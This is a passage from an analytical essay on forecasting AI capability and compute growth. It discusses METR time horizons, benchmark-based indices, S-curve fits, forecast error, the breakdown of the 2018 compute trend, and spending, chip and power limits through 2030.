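The faster pace may also apply only to some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes reinforcement learning easier. A fourth measure showed no similar speed-up, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect most changes. The 131-day rate seems a reasonable central assumption for software tasks like METR's, with the other two rates as a range. There is much less reason to use the 131-day rate for work that is hard to check.

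### A cross-check from other benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a partial check on METR's trend because it draws on many tests instead of one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Most benchmarks, however, are useful only for a short time. GPT-2 would score zero on a test of advanced mathematics, while the best recent models get almost everything right on the tests used in GPT-2's day.

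Their solution is to estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took tests in common with each of them. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

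Adding the same amount to every $C$ and $D$ would leave all the predictions unchanged, so they had to pin the scale down. They set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. (The published index uses the same approach with larger numbers.)

The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Release dates and training compute play no part in the scores, so the steady rise is a finding, as it is for METR. Ho and colleagues also compared the scores with METR's horizons and found a close relationship ($R^2$ of 0.85):

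$$h = e^{3.69C - 4.58}$$

with $h$ in minutes. At 0.55 units a year, horizons would grow 7.6-fold, doubling about every four months. This is close to METR's rate since 2023.

Extending the line gives a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, which the formula converts to roughly 1,900 hours. That is close to the 2,000 hours in the table and to the 2.5-year estimate. But Ho and colleagues give the horizon as 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. This roughly matches the formula only if a week means all 168 hours rather than 40 working hours, so anyone using the forecast should first confirm which is meant.

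The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the conversion formula comes from METR's own data and both measures lean toward tasks whose answers are easy to check. A single score also hides differences between models. For example, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming test and worse on one involving images.

Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the growth rate, and their best-fitting break was in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They then tested the detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, and it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. METR's data show a similar break, which makes the 2024 one more believable than the false-alarm rate alone would. It would still be a mistake to redraw a ten-year forecast every time the latest few models rise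 above the line.

### Exponential growth or an S-curve

All of this assumes that a straight line on a log scale is the right shape. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data support an S-curve at least as well. They fitted one to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found that the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on June 6, 2025.

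METR's explanation for not using an S-curve is that it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and that small differences in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. The algebra supports this. An S-curve with ceiling $K$, growth rate $r$ and inflection point $t_0$ is

$$h(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

Well before the inflection point, this is almost the same as

$$h(t) \approx K e^{-rt_0}\, e^{rt}$$

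The early data determine $r$ and the product $Ke^{-rt_0}$, but not the ceiling $K$ itself. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point later by one doubling time produces nearly the same early curve. Ceilings of 10 hours and 10,000 hours are about ten doublings apart, so at 131 days per doubling, two curves with nearly the same early data could have those ceilings and inflection points only about three and a half years apart. M. King Hubbert had the same difficulty forecasting American oil production, because the date of the peak depended on the total recoverable oil he assumed.

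So the dispute depends on whether the data already extend past the inflection point. The S-curve had a much lower mean squared error than METR's exponential curve (27 compared with 340), but Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon. In minutes, a 10% error on a 170-minute horizon adds 289 to the sum of squared errors, while a factor-of-two error on GPT-4's much shorter horizon adds about 30. The S-curve therefore depends mostly on a handful of models from 2025, whose horizons are also the least certain.

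Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that their curves have more adjustable parameters. They say they wanted to show that a plateau was plausible, not to prove that one was coming.

Later models provide a better test. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. On METR's original scale, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July, so the curve must have been near 100 minutes in June. That implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. The newer tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and the same increase would put the ceiling at about five hours.

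The simple S-curve was wrong within a few months. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in the month the paper appeared, and even the low end of the interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 hours, is well above either version of the ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI's basic abilities, with an inflection point in November 2024, and one for its reasoning, with an inflection point in June 2026. This model closely follows METR's exponential line until July 2026 and then levels off, so there has been less time to test it. The evidence so far is against it. METR still reported exponential growth on checkable tasks in November, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. However, a gradual levelling-off could still be hard to see after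 five months.

The idea behind this second model is useful even if its dates are wrong. Several technologies that each level off can combine to produce near-exponential growth, as long as new ones keep arriving. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for a product of $k$ S-curves. On a log scale, the slope of a single S-curve starts at its maximum and falls to zero. The slopes add up, so the product at first grows $k$ times as fast as one curve alone, then slows as each component levels off.

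In this simplified version, growth can only slow down, so a new component like reasoning has to arrive partway through to produce the speedup seen in the real record. A forecaster who expects METR's line to continue for ten years is assuming either that further improvements as large as reasoning models will arrive, or that existing ones will yield more than Ge and colleagues expected. A curve fitted to past horizons can't show whether either will happen.

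### How quickly forecast errors grow

Even if the growth rate never changes, forecasts get worse the further ahead they extend. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016) calculated how much worse. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift: each year it changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock with standard deviation $\sigma$.

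A forecaster estimates the fixed amount by averaging the past $m$ yearly changes, then extends it for $\tau$ years. There are two sources of error. The future shocks add up, which contributes a variance of $\sigma^2\tau$. The estimated slope is also slightly wrong, with a variance of $\sigma^2/m$, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every year, which contributes $\sigma^2\tau^2/m$. The total is approximately

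$$\sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The second term is larger than the first when $\tau > m$, and most of the expected error then comes from uncertainty about the slope. The table gives the typical error, as a multiple of $\sigma$, for METR's full record of about seven years and for the roughly three years from 2023.

| Years ahead | 7 years of data | 3 years of data |
|---|---|---|
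| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 6.6 |

With seven years of data, the error at ten years is about three times the error at two. Using only the data since 2023 reflects recent conditions but makes the ten-year error a third larger.

Suppose $\sigma$ is one doubling, a rough estimate from the scatter in METR's record readings since 2022, though there are too few readings to be sure. A ten-year forecast from seven years of data would then have a typical error of 4.9 doublings, or a factor of 30 in either direction. At 196 days per doubling, that is an error of about 2.6 years in the date a threshold is crossed. When something grows this fast, a forecast can be far off about the level in a given year and still be fairly close about when it will reach a threshold.

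Farmer and Lafond tested their method on historical costs for 53 technologies, including computer chips, solar panels and industrial chemicals. For various dates in the past, they made forecasts using only the data available then and compared them with what happened. The simplest version of the formula understated the errors because it ignored that a good or bad year tends to affect the next one. Once they allowed for this, the spread of errors grew as they forecast further ahead, much as the theory predicted, and one distribution described the errors reasonably well across very different technologies.

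This is some of the best evidence that extending a trend can work, but it supports a range rather than a single line. It also comes from technologies that had improved consistently enough to be worth including, and from costs, which are much easier to measure than what an AI model can do. Most importantly, the formula assumes that the growth rate stays the same. METR's doubling time has already changed once, so the errors in the table are better read as minimums.

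## Splitting compute growth into its causes

Most forecasts of AI capability rest on an assumption about training compute, which has been growing four- to fivefold a year. Whether it can keep doing so depends on where the growth came from. The compute in a developer's largest training run is the product of four things:

$$C = S \times P \times f \times L$$

Here $S$ is the developer's yearly spending on compute, $P$ is price-performance (how many FLOP a dollar buys), $f$ is the share of the developer's compute that goes to the largest run while it lasts, and $L$ is the length of the run in years. Because the four multiply, their growth factors multiply too:

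$$g_C = g_S \times g_P \times g_f \times g_L$$

Training compute grows 4.2-fold in a year if spending doubles, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much, the share stays the same, and runs get 1.5 times longer.

The same calculation works with real numbers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used computing capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, assumes that training runs achieve 40% of that. At this rate, OpenAI's chips could do about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. A training run that used a tenth of them for three months would use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as Grok 4's.

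### Causes that last and causes that run out

Epoch AI has measured a version of this split for the largest models released since 2018. The number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a log scale, that makes more chips responsible for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. (The three figures multiply to 3.6, not the measured 4.2, because records for some models are incomplete.)

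A faster chip usually costs more, so speed is not the same as price-performance, but the two have grown at similar rates. Taking longer runs and cheaper computing out of the 4.2-fold annual growth in compute leaves about a doubling each year from spending and share together.

| Cause | Recent growth per year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | 3-fold at OpenAI, 4-fold at Anthropic | Revenue and investors' money, and eventually the size of the economy |
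| Price-performance | about 1.4-fold | No known ceiling soon, but always slow |
| Share given to the largest run | uneven, and sometimes falling | 100% |
| Length of run | 1.4- to 1.5-fold | about nine months |

The limit on length comes from a trade-off. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting earlier gives the run more time, but commits it to older chips and older methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate $r$, the value of a run of length $L$ is proportional to

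$$L\,e^{-rL}$$

which is highest when $L = 1/r$. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result threefold a year and that price-performance rises 1.35-fold. That makes $r = \ln 3 + \ln 1.35 = 1.40$, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Epoch AI expects the largest training runs to reach 8.6 months around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. Lengthening runs to 8.6 months from the three and a half that Nesov assumes for recent models multiplies compute by about 2.5, but a developer can do that only once. After runs stop getting longer, fivefold yearly growth in compute would drop to about 3.6-fold if nothing else changed. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, which would cost more.

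Spending on one use of compute can grow faster than total compute spending if its share of the total rises, as happened at Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company's compute bill rose 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. The part spent on training, research and internal use rose faster, by 4.9-fold, because its share of the bill climbed from about 52% to 66%. Even if Anthropic stopped serving customers altogether, further increases in that share could multiply this spending by only another 1.5.

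The share of research compute that goes to the final training run can also fall. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, yet the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI reports. Most of the research budget goes to experiments rather than final training runs. So someone could forecast OpenAI's spending correctly and still be wrong about how much compute it uses to train its largest model.

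### The 3.4-month doubling

The best test of this approach is a trend that stopped holding. In May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, an analysis of the training runs behind well-known AI results. The compute used in the largest runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from October 2017. It had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown more than tenfold a year. Before 2012 it had doubled about every two years.

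OpenAI attributed some of the growth in compute to better chips, but most of it to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight graphics chips, and by 2016 large ones used up to a hundred. New methods then let a single project use far more. The hardware for the largest runs of 2018 still cost only a few million dollars, while the world was spending about a trillion dollars a year on computer hardware.

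The analysis named cost and physics as eventual limits and said that past trends could not show how long this one would last. It warned only against being confident that the trend would stop in the short term. Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further, telling a US House committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years.

### Two early warnings

Two months later Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out when the money would run out. The method needs three numbers: what the largest run costs now, how fast that cost is growing, and the most that anyone would pay. If the cost grows by a factor $g$ each year, the time left is

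$$T = \frac{\log(\text{most anyone would pay} / \text{cost now})}{\log g}$$

Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. Compute was growing about elevenfold a year and its price was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so costs were growing six- to ninefold a year. Carey assumed that a technology company would spend at most $20 billion and the US government at most $200 billion, which is about 1% of US output and similar to the Manhattan Project at its peak. At that rate, costs would reach the company's limit in three and a half to just over four years and the government's in four and a half to five and a half. Carey's own figures are a few months longer because of a small error in combining the two rates. Allowing for a thousandfold gain from specialized chips, Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

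As with the oil reserves, a much larger stock adds little time. A tenfold larger budget buys only about one more year.

The trend stopped much sooner than that. By early 2021 the record had risen by less than one doubling in three years, when a 3.4-month doubling time called for more than ten. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.)

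Lohn and Musser (2022) nevertheless found that the trend had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. Their report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *AI and Compute*, has the same title as OpenAI's analysis. The disagreement comes from the starting point, because AlphaGo Zero was an extreme case. Lohn and Musser fitted a line to many models, and it passes through about 20,000 petaflop/s-days at GPT-3's release. GPT-3 was some eight months behind that line, a small gap for such a noisy series. Extended back to October 2017, the line gives about 35 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero used more than 50 times that amount.

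Lohn and Musser then estimated the cost of following the trend at the rates Google charged for its AI chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. A training run on the trend line would have cost $450 million at the end of 2021, as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, costs would still have doubled about every four months and passed US GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027.

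They expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it had not already. They wrote that compute would keep growing, but that progress would depend more on better algorithms and chip designs. They advised governments to invest in skilled researchers instead of simply trying to outspend rivals on computing power.

### What happened to the trend

In the 93 months between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025, training compute that doubled every 3.4 months would have doubled about 27 times, growing by a factor of roughly 170 million. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶, so the actual increase was about 3,100-fold, or one doubling every eight months. A training run that kept to the 3.4-month trend would have used 55,000 times as much compute as Grok 4. At the prices Lohn and Musser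 used, it would have cost about $140 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

The size of the error depends on both endpoints. If growth is measured from Lohn and Musser's fitted line instead of from AlphaGo Zero, the actual increase was about 170,000-fold and the trend was too high by a factor of 1,000. For the later endpoint, a developer may have done a larger run than Grok 4's without disclosing it, but even a run ten times larger would leave the trend at least 100 times too high.

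The error in dates was smaller. Carey calculated that simulating a human brain for 18 years would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days, by a middle estimate, and that the trend would reach this level within three and a half years, by about the start of 2022. Grok 4 came close to it in 2025, using 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. The forecast was therefore about four years early on this milestone, although it was wrong by a factor of thousands about the size of runs in 2025.

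Compute kept growing after the trend broke. A 2024 Epoch AI analysis found that the compute used for the ten largest models at any time grew about sevenfold a year up to mid-2020, and 4.2-fold a year after a slowdown around 2018. The 4.2-fold rate excludes AlphaGo Zero and a closely related system because they used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the rate after 2018 to 3.3-fold. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute grew about 4.3-fold a year, or 1,700-fold in total.

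Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the slowdown occurred because experiments before 2018 were tiny compared with the computing power already available. Once researchers saw that larger models worked better, they could scale up quickly on existing machines. Beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to get. In terms of the identity, growth before 2018 came in large part from using up spare capacity, which can happen only once, while growth since then has relied on new spending.

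The critics were right that the growth rate would fall, and Carey meant the limits only as upper bounds. But the rate fell when a large training run cost about $10 million, roughly 1/2,000 of Carey's limit for a company. A calculation like this gives the latest date a trend can end, but something else may end it years earlier.

Developers found that customers and investors would pay for larger models, and they multiplied compute more than a thousandfold in five years. The critics did not predict this growth. Carey suggested that Moore's law might take over and let runs "continue to slowly grow", and Lohn and Musser expected researchers to turn to more specialized methods. In 2022, a forecaster who assumed a lower but still rapid rate would have done better than one who took the warnings as a reason to expect little growth.

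### Anthropic's spending, extended five years

The cost calculation also works on today's numbers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending close to $40 billion a year. For the first nine months of 2026, the company reported an increase of 329% over the year before, or a factor of 4.3 (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026).

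The table extends this spending at three rates. OpenAI's has been growing threefold.

| Late in the year | Fourfold growth | Threefold growth | Twofold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $40 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| 2027 | $160 billion | $120 billion | $80 billion |
| 2028 | $640 billion | $360 billion | $160 billion |
| 2029 | $2.6 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $320 billion |
| 2030 | $10 trillion | $3.2 trillion | $640 billion |
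| 2031 | $41 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the whole AI industry's capital spending in 2026 is approaching $1 trillion, about 3% of US output and almost 1% of the world's. If one company spent $41 trillion a year, its spending would exceed what the United States now produces. Unless AI makes the economy grow enormously, fourfold growth has to end before spending reaches that level, and probably by 2029.

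Contracts give some idea of spending over the next few years. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, of which about $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). That $70 billion is well short of the $160 billion that spending would reach if it quadrupled again, but it is a minimum. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and buys more when demand exceeds what it booked, as it did in the third quarter with $5 billion of short-term capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, about two and a half times its present spending.

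Paying for this growth doesn't look impossible yet. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the second, and it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. This evidence supports rapid growth for another year or two but has little bearing on 2031.

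### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

Leading developers' computing power has also been growing faster than the supply of chips. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. OpenAI could outpace the total because it started with a small share of it. Even at the end of 2025, it used only 10–15% of the AI compute in operation, and the five largest developers together probably used less than half. The rest served smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video models, and other uses.

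If developers with a combined share $s$ grow by a factor $g_{\text{lab}}$ each year and the world's capacity grows by $g_{\text{world}}$, they will be using all of it after

$$T = \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln(g_{\text{lab}}/g_{\text{world}})}$$

years. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples. They would double their share in two and a half years, have about 80% within five and run out of room after five and a half. But the computing power of newly sold chips has lately grown only 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grew at that rate too, the two companies would run out of room in about three and a half years.

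In practice they would slow down before reaching 100%, because other buyers would not give up all their chips. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth from then on would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

This does not imply a sudden halt, because even with flat spending, the world's stock of chips would keep growing for years as each year's purchases added more and better chips. The share can also rise in jumps. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data center from xAI, a competitor, which increased Anthropic's capacity at once without adding to the world's supply of chips.

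### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov combines these factors in a forecast. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips, and planned to use a site with 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. That is a 160-fold rise in computing speed over four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, and higher spending accounts for the rest of the growth. The 2026 system costs roughly $25 billion. If the trend continued, a 2028 system would cost $140 billion and a 2030 system $770 billion.

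Nesov considers $140 billion barely plausible and $770 billion out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once spending stops growing, only improvements in price-performance increase compute, and growth falls from 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold. Training systems would become 2,000 times faster from 2022 to 2028, but at 1.4-fold a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

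One reader objection to the post was that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink, making chips cheaper. Nesov replied that this could cut the cost of a training system by 60% at most, which would save less than three of the 22 years. Another reader based an estimate on chip supply instead of spending. In that estimate, after the slowdown, chip output would grow 1.3-fold a year and chip efficiency 1.2-fold, so total compute would grow about 1.55-fold a year. Nesov got nearly the same figure by assuming that spending would grow by 10% a year, which brings the second factor of 2,000 forward to about 2045.

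A third objection points the other way, because chip companies pay for research out of their sales. If spending on chips levels off, price-performance may improve more slowly too. The four causes in the identity are not independent, and a forecaster who changes one and holds the others fixed may miss this.

The arithmetic is correct, but the date depends on revenue. In the discussion under the post, a winning AI company's income was estimated at around $100 billion a year if the models did not get much better. Anthropic's annualized revenue was already $68 billion by the third quarter of 2026, so spending may be able to grow for longer than Nesov assumed. However, the largest systems may be arriving late. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* gives an expected size of 2 gigawatts for the training systems of 2028, compared with 5 gigawatts if the trend from 2022 to 2026 had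 continued. Very large data centers take years to build, so such delays can slow growth even when funding is available.

With no further growth in share or length, the identity suggests that compute will grow 1.4-fold a year after 2028 if spending stays flat, and 2.8-fold if it doubles every year. The history of the 2018 trend is a reason not to rely only on the lower figure.

### What slower compute would do to capability

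Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect compute growth to METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, $A$:

$$Y \propto (AC)^{\gamma}$$

They estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with the same algorithms makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

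Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which also use compute. With $E$ for experimental compute, the model borrows an equation from the economics of innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out, and $\lambda$ measures how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. It can stay steady only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, so algorithms end up growing at $\lambda/\beta$ times the rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate $r$, measured on a log scale, the horizon grows at the rate

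$$\gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) r$$

The horizon's growth rate is a constant multiple of $r$, the growth rate of compute, so halving $r$ halves the horizon's growth rate. Compute contributes both through training and through the search for better algorithms.

To check the exponent, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms. On log scales, the plot of horizon against compute was close to a straight line, with a similar slope in each family (an R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after adjusting for how efficiently developers trained each model). They regard this as supportive but not decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models.

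The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. It keeps growth at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. AI would then be able to do tasks that take a person a month with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. It would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

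Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the journey falls after the slowdown. Suppose growth slows by a factor $k$ at time $t_s$, and the old trend would have reached a milestone at $t^*$. The milestone then arrives late by

$$(k-1)(t^* - t_s)$$

If compute growth falls from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year, $k$ is about 3.8. A milestone due one year after the slowdown would arrive nearly three years late, and one due after three years would arrive more than eight years late. The next table applies the same proportional rule to the horizon's doubling time, starting from METR's long-run rate and from its rate since 2023.

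| Spending after the slowdown | Compute growth per year | Horizon doubling time, if 7 months before | If 4.3 months before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.4-fold | 26 months | 16 months |
| Up 10% a year | 1.54-fold | 21 months | 13 months |
| Doubling each year | 2.8-fold | 9 months | 5 months |

Whitfill and colleagues tested two of their assumptions. Their results change little if the number of human researchers matters as well as compute, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The results change much more if the returns to compute shrink as models get larger, in which case week-long tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two.

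The most important assumption is that compute, rather than labor, limits research progress. If AI systems could do the work of researchers and find better algorithms without more compute, progress could continue or even speed up while compute growth slowed. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this from their model and say that their forecast holds only until it happens.

The model also treats the effect of slower compute growth as nearly immediate. One commenter on Nesov's post guessed that even if developers stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall by half, because they would learn to use what they had more efficiently. If so, a slowdown in 2028 might not show up clearly in AI models until about 2030.

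The proof that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth starts from the observation that both rates had been steady since 2019. But horizons have grown faster since 2023, without a similar jump in the growth of training compute. Either reasoning models made each unit of compute more productive, or something other than compute contributed, and the formula cannot predict the next such change.

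The faster progress also shortens the delay. METR measured a 50% horizon of 16 hours in May 2026. Reaching one working month, or about 167 hours, would take 3.4 more doublings. The horizon would get there around August 2027 if it doubles every 131 days, or around March 2028 if it doubles every 196 days. A slowdown in compute growth at the start of 2028 would therefore hardly affect this milestone.

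The 80% horizon is about a quarter as long, so it needs two more doublings to reach a month. At the faster rate it gets there in the spring of 2028, and even a slowdown as severe as Nesov's would delay it by less than a year. At the slower rate it gets there in the spring of 2029, and the same slowdown would delay it by about three and a half years. A seven-year delay is too long for the kind of software task METR uses, given how much models have improved since Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast. It is still a reasonable warning for milestones that the current trend wouldn't reach until the 2030s.

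## Shortages, prices, building times and investors

In forecasts like the one by Whitfill and colleagues, slower compute growth delays AI milestones. When that growth slows depends on how buyers, builders and lenders react as AI systems get more expensive.

A shortage raises prices, which sets off the responses that the 1975 oil film left out. New capacity arrives after a delay, and investors then judge whether it earned back its cost and decide how much to fund next. The oil market went through all of these steps between 1973 and 1986.

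| Step | Oil | AI compute | Time it takes in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand outruns supply | An Arab embargo cut supplies in 1973 | AI agents use many times more compute per user than chatbots | Months |
| Prices rise, or sellers ration | Crude roughly quadrupled, and Americans queued for gasoline | Developers limit usage, and chip rents go up | Days to weeks |
| Users economise or switch | Drivers bought smaller cars, and power companies changed fuels | Users move to smaller models | Weeks to months |
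| Suppliers invest | Companies drilled in Alaska and the North Sea | Cloud companies order data centers, and chipmakers order equipment | Months |
| New capacity arrives | Alaska's largest field took nine years from discovery to pipeline | Data centers and chip factories open | One to five years |
| Investors judge the return | The oil price more than halved in 1986, and many drillers failed | Share prices and bond yields move | Daily |

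A shortage can turn into a glut because new capacity takes time to build, and suppliers who all invest when prices are highest also deliver at about the same time. A shortage of compute won't necessarily raise prices permanently, because each generation of chips does more computing per dollar. New oil, by contrast, often cost more because it came from places where it was harder to extract.

### What the world could build by 2030

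In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. For each of several physical limits, it estimated the resources one developer could obtain and the largest training run they would allow.

| Limit | Available to one developer by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
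| Chips | the equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments or their equivalent) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | no fixed quantity | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits training because a model must process its data in batches, one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time. Developers can make the batches larger, but beyond a certain size this stops helping much.

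Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. It expected power to be the first limit reached, followed by chips.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on 16,000 H100 chips. With cooling and supporting hardware each chip needs about 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts in all. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a simpler number format to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. The power needed is therefore

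$$27\ \text{MW} \times \frac{5{,}000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \approx 5{,}600\ \text{MW}$$

or about 6 gigawatts. Developers can afford this, since even in 2030 Epoch AI expected the power supply to cost only about 40% as much as the chips it feeds. Time is the harder part. A gas or solar plant takes under two years to build, but a long-distance transmission line takes about ten, and new power plants in the United States have recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection.

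Construction has kept up well so far. By mid-2026 the largest known data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 1.1 gigawatts of power and the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has since overtaken it. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI data centers* puts the doubling time for power at ten months. If both trends continued, a single site would reach 6 gigawatts in mid-2028 and, in spring 2029, the 20 million H100-equivalents needed for the 2030 run.

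The largest known training run is smaller than existing data centers could support. If training compute had grown fourfold a year since GPT-4, the largest run would have reached about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. The New Carlisle site could complete a run of that size in three months at 40% utilization, but the largest known run, Grok 4's, used a quarter as much compute. Either a developer has done a bigger run without disclosing it, or developers have found better uses for the machines. In both cases, a lack of power or chips doesn't explain why the largest known run isn't bigger.

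Chip supply is also ahead of what the 2024 estimate required. Epoch AI calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs a world supply of nearly 100 million H100-equivalents if one developer can get a fifth of the world's chips. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which was 10–15% of the AI compute in operation and implies a world total of 11 to 17 million. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 100 million by the middle of 2028.

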